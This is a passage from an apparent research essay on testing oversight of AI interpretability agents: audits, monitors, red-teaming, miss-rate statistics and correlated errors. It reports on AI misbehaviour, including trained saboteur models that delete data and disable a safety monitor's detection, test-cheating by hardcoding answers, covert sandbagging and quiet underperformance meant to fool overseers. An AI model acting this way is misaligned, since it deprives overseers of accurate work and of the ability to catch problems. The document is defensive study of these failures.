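In a later paper, *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. An agent using it succeeded 59% of the time overall, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. That is only one percentage point above the 58% for scaffolded text completion in the table.

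These success rates are generous in one respect, because a run can succeed even when nine of the agent's ten guesses are wrong. All 56 models also have a hidden behaviour, so the results don't measure how often the agent would report one in a normal model. A red-team evaluation should therefore include some normal models.

### Good tools that don't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by having a judge model decide whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test made no difference to the agent's performance, or worsened it. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

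In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time following these false leads.

The agent could also have the right evidence and fail to understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

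A monitor might do well on test transcripts and still be useless if reviewers ignore its flags or don't understand them. A red-team evaluation should therefore test each part and the whole system, up to the decision to accept or reject a finding.

In AuditBench, the target models hide something and the agent tries to find it, so the benchmark doesn't test an overseer. To test one, a team could tell the agent in some runs to conceal what it finds, then check whether the overseer notices.

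An agent that isn't really looking will be hard to notice if an honest agent usually fails anyway. With chat alone, the AuditBench agent missed the behaviour 64.5% of the time. An honest agent with that record would miss the behaviours of five randomly chosen models about 11% of the time (0.645⁵), so five failures in a row wouldn't be strong evidence of dishonesty. With the best tool in the table, the figure would be about 1.3% (0.42⁵). Better tools therefore also make a dishonest agent easier to notice. The test works only if the agent can't tell the planted models from the real ones; otherwise it could search the planted ones properly.

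### Planted behaviours and natural ones

A planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that developed by itself. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military conversation. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to find in some models than in others when they applied four interpretability techniques. The most realistic training method, mixing the quirk into the model's original training data, often produced the models that were hardest to interpret.

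Planting a behaviour can also make the model worse in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined a published set of models with planted behaviours and found that they had kept about 86% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 47% for natural-looking reasoning. In a second set, one simple interpretability method worked better on models that had kept more of their general ability. A team that plants a behaviour should check that the model still talks and reasons normally. Otherwise the agent may fail because the model is damaged, or succeed because the planted behaviour is unusually obvious.

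Researchers can also get known answers about behaviours that nobody planted, because anyone can edit a prompt and check how the model's responses change. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds odd behaviours in a model's responses to real user prompts, edits the prompts and measures what changes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a short computer function in 26 of 30 answers. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

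Karvonen and colleagues then asked an agent to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. Three tools that read activations did not improve its predictions, though all three had helped in earlier tests on planted behaviours. The researchers suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. The tools' output tended to mention both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them.

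This is a good reason not to rely on planted behaviours alone. It doesn't show that interpretability agents are useless on natural behaviours, because the agent wasn't allowed to run causal tests, which would have come close to revealing the answer. A team could add a few dozen natural behaviours for roughly $1 to $2 per investigation.

### Anthropic's overt saboteurs

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues), published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes a test of the audit the company runs before releasing a model. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers, and mixed them with two benign versions. Petri, an automated auditing agent, generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two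 hours to judge them.

The researcher identified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being a saboteur and each benign model less than 50%. Petri's own summary and average scores clearly pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had almost always flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when Petri combined thousands of results. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The overseer of an interpretability agent should likewise read some of the transcripts that a monitor flags, not just a summary of them.

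The test was difficult partly because its benign models misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues think Petri alone would have found all three saboteurs if it had compared them with the released version of Sonnet 4.5.

The main limit of the test is that Anthropic hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. Some wrote in their reasoning that they intended to sabotage the company. One was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose bad work looked like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch, and they haven't seen their auditing agents investigate this effectively. The test therefore provides good evidence that the audit would catch a model that sabotages openly, but little evidence about whether it would catch one that quietly does poor research.

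### Reading a suspicion score

The red team's runs also show how well a monitor or reviewer separates bad research from good. A common measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the same quantity as the AUC used to score features. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

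Suppose three bad runs score 80, 60 and 30, and four good runs score 50, 40, 20 and 10. There are 12 ways to pair a bad run with a good one. The bad runs with scores of 80 and 60 are above all four good runs, and the one with a score of 30 is above two. The bad run scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

Shenoy and colleagues tested whether people and models could tell sabotaged AI safety research from honest research. People with AI assistance had an AUROC of 0.59 and the best model had 0.74, so neither could do so reliably.

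An overseer can't choose a threshold from an AUROC alone, so the team should also report the detection rate at the false-alarm rate it plans to use. Monitors with the same AUROC can differ widely at that rate. One monitor with an AUROC of 0.75 might score half of the bad runs above every good run and the other half at random, which would let it catch at least half of the bad runs with no false alarms. Another might score all the bad runs slightly higher than typical good ones, and catch very few at any threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably low.

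### How much a clean result proves

If the safeguards catch every false finding in a test, the true miss rate probably isn't zero. When each finding has the same chance m of getting through, and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 trials this is about 4.9%. In other words, safeguards that miss one false finding in 20 would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result. (For larger tests, 3 divided by the number of trials gives almost the same answer.)

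| Independent trials | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

By this calculation, Anthropic's audit could miss as many as 63% of saboteurs like the three it caught. Anthropic has other reasons to trust the audit, such as the clear evidence the researcher found in each case, but three models are too few to estimate its miss rate. Taylor and colleagues likewise think their ten models are too few to support any statistical guarantee.

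Independent trials are hard to create. If the red team invents six errors and plants each one in ten networks, it has 60 trials but only six kinds of error. A monitor will probably catch all ten copies of an error or miss all ten, depending on whether it can recognize that kind of error. In the worst case, the test counts as only six trials, and the upper bound is 39%. It is usually better to invent new kinds of error than to plant more copies of the old ones.

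The bound also covers only the kinds of error the red team tried, in the proportions it tried them. Suppose a test includes 12 kinds of error with five examples of each, and the safeguards catch every example of 11 kinds and none of the twelfth. The overall miss rate is about 8%, which may be a reasonable forecast for honest mistakes if the mix is realistic, but would be far too low for a dishonest agent that had learned to make the twelfth kind. Teams should report a miss rate for each kind of error and focus most on the highest.

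### A half-hearted red team

A weak red team makes safeguards look better than they are, as Taylor and colleagues' exercise shows. In a practice game, the red team made only "a token effort", and the blue team's methods mostly worked, although they missed one underperforming model. In the main game, the red team tried hard. After 160 hours of work, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging the other three. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

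The practice game was useful for its purpose, which was to check that the procedure worked and that neither team learned things it shouldn't. But if the overseers had stopped there, they would have been much too confident in their methods.

A model is a convenient red team because it can produce hundreds of attempts cheaply, but it may refuse the task, make little effort, or lack the skill to invent a plausible false finding. An untrusted model might also hold back on purpose so that its overseers trust the safeguards too much. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted by Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

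A team can reduce the problem by testing the red team before relying on it. The referee can show the red team's findings to researchers who have only the final report, with no monitor and no replications. If these researchers also reject most of the findings, the red team is too weak to test the safeguards well. The referee should also exclude attempts in which the red team refused, crashed or submitted something true. If only 20 of 60 attempts contained a plausible false finding and the safeguards caught all 20, the upper bound on the miss rate is 14%, not the 4.9% obtained by counting all 60.

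The red team should also know how the safeguards work, have several rounds to improve its attacks, and include people who get credit for breaking the safeguards. If human experts find a weakness that the model never found, the team should distrust results in which the model finds no weaknesses.

### Results from ordinary code

Shenoy and colleagues list earlier tests of control safeguards, most of which used software, general office-style agent tasks or machine-learning engineering. An overseer shouldn't assume the results carry over to interpretability, because it has few automatic tests like those for software, and correct code can still lead to a false conclusion. A monitor that is good at finding bugs may never have had to judge whether an experiment supports a claim.

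Some interpretability findings, however, may be easier to check than a change to a large program, because a trusted script can repeat an ablation in minutes. Shenoy and colleagues studied research projects, so their results are more relevant here than tests on code. But most of those projects were about how models behave, and few of the claims could have been checked with one standard causal test.

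AuditBench and the Anthropic exercise don't provide miss rates for dishonest interpretability agents, because in both the investigator was honest and only the target models were suspect. Until someone publishes such rates, a team has to measure its own, on the job it wants the agent to do. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the agent's underlying model.

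## Small errors that add up when findings cannot be checked

A test with planted errors works only if somebody knows the right answers, which isn't the case for many of the findings that people most want from an interpretability agent. For those findings, the earlier checks may not reliably catch a diffuse failure, in which many small errors add up to serious harm.

Suppose a company has an agent label 10,000 features of a new model. One ambiguous feature is active on passages about bargaining and on passages containing threats, and the agent labels it "negotiation". The label is defensible, and a reviewer would probably accept it. But the agent makes a couple of hundred such choices, always picking the more innocent reading. Later the safety team counts the labels that mention threats or manipulation, finds very few, and concludes that the model has few mechanisms for manipulating people.

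That conclusion could be badly wrong, even though no single label did any harm, because the errors are in the same direction. If the agent had picked the innocent and sinister readings equally often, the team's count would have been roughly right. A habit picked up in training would have the same effect on the count as the deliberate, slightly bad work described in Anthropic's diffuse sandbagging pathway.

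### Christiano's low-stakes case

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano gives a reason to be fairly relaxed about small errors. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and only the average over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

In such a situation, developers don't have to anticipate every difficult case. When the system meets an unfamiliar kind of input, it does badly for a while, they train it on the new cases, and it adapts before the losses amount to much. Christiano expresses this as a limit on the total loss compared with a well-aligned system. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can gain or lose, k the delay before retraining (counted in decisions) and T the total number of decisions. The total loss should then stay within a fixed multiple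 of

ρk√T

Dividing by T, the number of decisions, gives an average loss per decision of at most a constant multiple of ρk/√T. This limit halves whenever T quadruples. Mathematicians can prove limits like this for simpler kinds of model, and Christiano argues less formally that something similar should hold for neural networks.

The argument applies to feature labels only if three conditions hold: no small group of decisions matters much, correction comes before any irreversible harm, and the training signal is higher for good decisions than for bad ones. Labels can meet the first two because one wrong label usually does little harm and an agent can always relabel the feature. But the first fails if someone uses a few of the labels as alarms, and the second fails if a company releases a model's weights based on the labels.

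The third condition is the main problem here. Christiano assumes a good training signal and uses the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding one. If reviewers can't tell a right label from a wrong one, retraining on their verdicts will teach the agent to write labels that reviewers like. Christiano warns that a situation can then deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand", even if nothing abrupt happens.

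### Auditing 10,000 labels

A random audit is the obvious way to find out whether labels are any good. Suppose that 2% of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and that a checker examines 200 of them at random. If the checker recognises a share d of the wrong labels it sees, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02d)²⁰⁰

A perfect checker (d = 1) has a 98% chance of finding at least one error, while a checker who recognises only a tenth of errors has a 33% chance.

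The audit also works badly if the errors are few but important. Suppose instead that only 20 of the labels matter for the safety team's conclusion, and all 20 are wrong. Each has a 2% chance of being sampled, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, again about 33%.

| What is wrong | Perfect checker finds at least one | Checker who recognises a tenth of errors |
|---|---|---|
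| 200 labels out of 10,000 | 98% | 33% |
| The 20 labels that matter | 33% | 4% |

The checker would need to sample about 1,400 labels to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 20. Someone who knew which labels mattered could check all 20, but often nobody knows which ones matter until a colleague starts relying on one.

A checker can also find errors and still miss the problem. The perfect checker will see about four wrong labels among the 200, estimate an error rate of 2%, and reasonably call the labels good. The weaker checker, who recognises only a tenth of errors, will usually see none. With no errors seen in 200 labels, the usual 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1.5%, but the weaker checker should multiply this by ten, so the audit is compatible with 15% of the labels being wrong.

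The team can estimate d by planting wrong labels, but it can only plant kinds of error that someone on the team can recognise. Automatic scores don't help with the other kinds, because a single feature's score varies so much between draws of examples that a slightly wrong label doesn't stand out.

It helps to record whether each wrong label makes the feature sound safer or more dangerous than it is. If errors were equally likely to go either way, a checker who found 12 wrong labels would see 11 or more that make the feature sound safer only about 0.3% of the time. Such a result would be much more worrying than the error rate alone. But at an error rate of 2%, even a perfect checker would have to go through about 600 labels to find 12 errors.

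### A hundred findings may be worth nine

A large body of findings can look convincing through sheer quantity. If the errors in the findings are independent, they tend to cancel out, and the average of n findings has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one finding's error. If the errors have an average correlation of r, the variance of the average is instead

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

This is the variance that a smaller number of fully independent findings would have:

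effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 findings with a correlation r of 0.1, the effective number is 100/10.9, or about 9. Adding more findings barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 10 here.

| Average correlation | 100 findings are worth | 10,000 findings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

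Researchers have measured correlations much higher than 0.1 when several language models judge the same items. The nine models that Kohli tested had an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, found that 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using models from different developers helped only modestly.

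The problem looks even worse in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

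These studies compare different models on the same question. A body of interpretability findings usually comes from one agent answering many different questions, and its errors could be more or less correlated than errors across models. A team can roughly estimate this correlation by testing the agent on networks with known answers, in batches that each cover a different topic or method. For example, if the agent got 20% of its findings wrong and each batch had 50 findings, independent errors would give an average of 10 wrong findings per batch, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A correlation of 0.1 within batches would raise the standard deviation to 6.9, so some batches would have almost no errors and others would have far more than 10.

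### False confidence without scheming

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this worry to AI safety research as a whole. It examines a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be catastrophically overconfident even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

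Their argument starts from a distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. The dangerous tasks are the hard-to-supervise fuzzy ones, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

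Some findings depend on judgements that are hard to check, such as what an experiment on a small, specially trained model implies about a frontier model, or how to combine many uncertain results into a single estimate. Even routine-looking work involves such judgements, including which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a transcript.

People make errors on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues think an agent's errors will be harder to find. One reason is that developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent makes two kinds of error equally often, and reviewers catch 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, or half of all errors. If training reduces each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, the first kind falls to a tenth of its old frequency and the second only to nine tenths. The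 agent now makes half as many errors, but reviewers catch only 18% of them, down from half.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model under test. Future agents may use arguments that people can't follow. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully. Because copies of one model share weights and training data, a mistake in one project is likely to turn up in others.

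Correct findings can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers were independent, together they would lower the probability to about 0.02%. But if a 10% chance remains that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way, the probability is about 2%, more than 80 times higher, even if none of the papers contains an error.

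Choosing a few key papers would simplify the sum, but if the agent chooses them, the assessment depends on its judgement about which papers matter. The formula for the effective number doesn't solve the problem either, because it uses only correlations between pairs. Three findings can look independent when compared in pairs and still be connected in a way that guarantees at least one of them is wrong.

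Scientists usually correct errors like these by trying things and seeing what happens. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Griffin, also at the UK institute, argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that safety research may lack feedback that is both safe and direct. Testing a drug in a dish is safe, but the results may not predict its effect on patients. Giving it to a patient is more informative, but the information might come too late to prevent harm. Deploying a very powerful model would likewise be the most direct test of whether it is safe, but could cause the harm the test was meant to detect.

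Bowkis and colleagues describe what could happen, but they don't measure how many undetected errors current research contains. They do cite high rates of bad behaviour on difficult work. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. But they concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their selection argument seems the strongest, because it requires only reviewers with a consistent blind spot and an agent trained on their approval, and both are common.

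### Does a feature "represent deception"?

Suppose an agent reports that a certain feature represents deception. A safety team could use such a feature as an alarm, but the report could mean at least four things.

| Possible meaning | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The feature is active on texts about lying | Held-out passages |
| Turning the feature up or down changes how often the model makes false statements | Steering |
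| The feature is active when the model itself is deceiving someone | Examples of the model deceiving and being honest, correctly labelled |
| The model uses this feature, and not a related one, to deceive | New experiments on which rival explanations make different predictions |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) ranks claims about features in a similar way. The weakest claim is that the network's activations contain some information about a concept, and the strongest is an explanation that predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) points out that a direction can reliably change a model's behaviour while mixing several correlated features. A steering experiment can therefore succeed even if the "deception" feature it uses really represents secrecy, fiction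 or conflict.

A script can do most of the work for the first two meanings. The third requires examples that someone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers have too few. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something, and identifies three obstacles to labelling it.

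The first obstacle is that deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may be trying to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining leads to the garden. One could test this by seeing what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. The second obstacle is that a model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions. The third is that a prompt may change what the model believes, so that a statement that contradicts its earlier answers is sincere.

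*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) shows why the accuracy of automatic feature labels matters. In its experiments, 38 models played a game in which a player with a secret role does best by lying about it, and every model lied at least once. In Google's Gemma, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive during the lies, and only one about secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, adjusting more than 100 features related to deception did not stop the lying, although adjusting a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

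The labels may have been wrong, or the features may have been inactive because the models were playing a role. The models lied in a game, so by Smith and colleagues' standards it isn't clear that they were deceiving anyone strategically. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary. A larger sample would reduce some of the uncertainty, but it wouldn't settle what counts as deception.

Suppose an interpretability agent tests 100 candidate features on role-play examples, a reasonable choice because such examples are easy to produce. It finds 30 that separate the deceptive examples from the honest ones, and the team combines them into an alarm. The agent has measured each feature correctly, and reviewers who repeat the measurements on the same kind of example will get the same results. But if role-play and strategic deception work differently inside the model, all 30 findings fail together,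 and testing another thousand features on role-play examples would not reveal the problem.

The team may only need the alarm to work, whatever the features really represent. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes finding something the model genuinely represents from constructing "a useful fiction" that helps to predict and steer it, which is good enough for many purposes. But the alarm has to work in the one situation for which the team has no confirmed examples, and its record in other situations is weak evidence that it will.

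### Carlsmith's case for normal science

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful about judging this kind of work. He divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a clear measure has improved. In normal science, such as biology or physics, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was good and what it means, but experiments and mathematics constrain the answers. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people mostly have to think and argue, and they must judge the work before they can see the answer.

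Carlsmith counts much safety research as normal science, including work that traces a model's circuits and confirms them by intervening on features. People have a good record of judging normal science, so he expects that they can judge this research too. Researchers also have better access to a neural network than neuroscientists have to a brain, and can run experiments at the speed of a computer. Companies that want to automate biology or software research will have to solve similar evaluation problems, which gives them a commercial reason to work on evaluation.

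Researchers can test a claim about what a component does. If an agent says that an attention head copies names, a sceptic can swap the names and check whether the head copies the new ones. Researchers will probably discard wrong explanations of this kind over time, much as they do in other experimental fields, because an error that survives one check may still fail the next.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. Scientists using the same methods could make this mistake in study after study, and reviewers with the same training would see nothing wrong. The field did eventually reform its statistics, so Carlsmith could fairly call this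 a success for normal science, though a slow one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other common methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results. An overseer can do this without knowing the right explanation of the real network. If an agent unknowingly receives some randomised networks and explains 40% of their features as confidently as it explains those of real networks, its confidence is weak evidence that its explanations are correct.

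But the paper calls this a low bar. A finding can pass because it reflects something real and still describe it wrongly, since several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. A team might also measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example by showing that a concept can be read from the activations and reporting that the network uses it. More experiments help with these problems only if somebody thinks of one that would distinguish between the explanations.

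Carlsmith doesn't claim that normal science covers everything. He regards a safety case, the argument that a particular model is safe enough, as partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. He also notes that a bad evaluation in ordinary AI research wastes a training run, but there might be no second try after a mistake in a safety case.

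Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first, then using it to improve the methods for judging everything else. Interpretability is one of his examples. He isn't sure how much a huge amount of expert-level interpretability research would help people decide when to trust an AI, but he says it could plausibly help quite a lot. The plan could work if the early findings are mostly claims that experiments can settle. If they include many claims like "this feature represents deception", any unnoticed assumptions behind them would end up in the tools for judging later research.

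### Anthropic's automated researchers

The best evidence that agents can do useful safety research is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), which Anthropic published in August 2026. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, describe it in writing before seeing any results, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score from a separate program.

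The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved on each benchmark:

share closed = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

For each behaviour, the program combined the shares from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall.

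| Behaviour | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (giving in to disguised harmful requests) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model both on benchmarks the agents could optimise and on one they never saw, and the gains carried over to larger models. The methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours for which those researchers made proposals. That comparison favours the agents, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts,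 usually an agent rerunning an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance.

This is strong evidence that agents can do some trustworthy safety research. But Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because a benchmark measures whether a method works, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of relying on human judgement instead. For a failure that has no benchmark, their agents would have "nothing to hill-climb against". Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

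Building the benchmarks also involves human judgement. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. If 11% of a benchmark's examples were faulty, a sample of 25 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. For deception, the agents optimised scores on parts of MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs. Smith and colleagues use an example from another part of MASK to show how hard it can be to tell lying from role-play. Closing 82% of the gap is a real improvement on the benchmark, but whether honesty improved by as much depends on which responses were lies and which were role-play, and the benchmark can't determine that.

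The study also contains a small example of errors adding up. The scoring program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, as measured by three tests. One of these, IFEval, checks whether a model follows precise instructions. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The program accepted every drop because each could have been due to chance.

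Ten drops out of ten are harder to attribute to chance. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would fall only once in 1,024 times. The ten methods used only five target models, so the results may be correlated, but even five independent scores would all fall only once in 32 times. Chen and colleagues noticed and reported the pattern, which was possible because they had a score for every method. If an agent interpreted ten experiments slightly too generously, there would be no comparable set of scores to show the pattern.

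### Findings that have no benchmark

Neither reply fully applies to a finding such as "this feature represents deception". Anthropic's agents need a score, and nobody can write one for this claim without first deciding which examples are deceptive. Carlsmith's argument applies to more of the claim, but only to the parts that predict experimental results, which researchers can test. People must still judge which examples to use, what "deception" means and whether the finding is relevant to a future model.

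An overseer can still measure how good that judgement is. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on tasks that are hard for a non-expert to judge but easy for an expert. An interpretability team could give non-specialists an agent's findings about a well-understood circuit, have them use the team's usual safeguards, and compare their verdicts with those of specialists. Another suggestion is to use finished research projects whose results appeared after the agent's training data ends. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one team hide errors throughout a collection of papers while another team looks for them. This would test for accumulated errors more directly than planting errors one at a time.

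A team can also keep a list of the assumptions behind each finding and count how many findings depend on each assumption. In the deception example, all 30 features would depend on the assumption that role-play resembles strategic deception. Testing that assumption once would be more useful than rechecking any of the features. The list can include only assumptions that somebody has noticed, so someone outside the project should help write it.

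Varying the methods is another way to make a body of findings more informative. With 100 findings, reducing the average correlation from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the effective number of independent findings from about 9 to about 34. If the correlation stayed at 0.1, adding more findings could not raise that number above 10.

Agents probably won't produce this variety unless someone asks for it. In Anthropic's study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach, and 95% of the methods for reducing power seeking shared a different one. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judge model rated as sufficiently new, the winning methods became more original and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. It didn't matter much that most of the agents had the same idea, because a benchmark picked the winner, but a team without a benchmark could easily mistake the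 agents' agreement for confirmation.

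## Deciding what an agent's finding may be used for

A team will often have to use findings it can't fully verify. A finding too weak to justify releasing a model may still be a good reason to spend an afternoon on an experiment. The standard of evidence should therefore depend on how the team plans to use the finding and how much harm that use would cause if the finding were false.

### Four uses of one finding

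Suppose an agent reports that a feature is active when the target model hides a failed step from its user. A researcher might treat this as a lead and read some transcripts in which the feature is active. Another team might use the feature to sort 5,000 transcripts for a study of why the model hides failures. Engineers might build a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature is active. The people preparing a release might cite the feature's inactivity throughout testing as evidence that the model doesn't hide failures.

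In the table, each use requires the checks in its own row and in the rows above it.

| Use | Checks | Harm if the finding is false |
|---|---|---|
| Lead for a researcher | A transcript monitor's score, and a specific example to look at | Some wasted hours |
| Input to further experiments | A held-out score or a causal test run by a trusted script, and a replication of the main result | Errors in every later result that depends on it |
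| Basis of a monitor or other tool | Detection and false-alarm rates on labelled examples from the setting where people will use the tool | Needless alarms, or missed cases that everyone assumes the tool would catch |
| Evidence that a model is safe to release | A red-team evaluation of the whole search, a replication on another developer's backbone, and review by someone outside the project | Release of a dangerous model, perhaps irreversibly |

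Most leads don't justify a full review. If 20% of an agent's findings are false and a 2.2-hour review catches 70% of those, each review has a 14% chance of catching a false finding. The review saves time overall only if relying on a false finding would waste more than about 16 hours (2.2 / 0.14). Following up a lead usually takes less time than that, but a month of experiments that relies on a finding takes far more.

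A finding can also be put to a more demanding use without anyone deciding that it should be. For example, a colleague might find a label in a database, not know that it was only a lead, and build an alarm on it. The database should therefore show which checks each finding has passed and the most demanding use those checks support. It should also record who relies on each finding, so that the team can warn them if it turns out to be false.

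When a finding is used to build a tool, it matters less whether the agent's explanation is right, because the team can measure how well the tool works. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect it in real time. The team should also compare the tool with simpler ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons to use as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a team with enough labelled examples may not need the agent's finding.

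### Alarms and all-clears

In the example, most people use the feature's activity as a reason to investigate, but the release team uses its inactivity as a reason to stop investigating, and that use requires a different kind of evidence.

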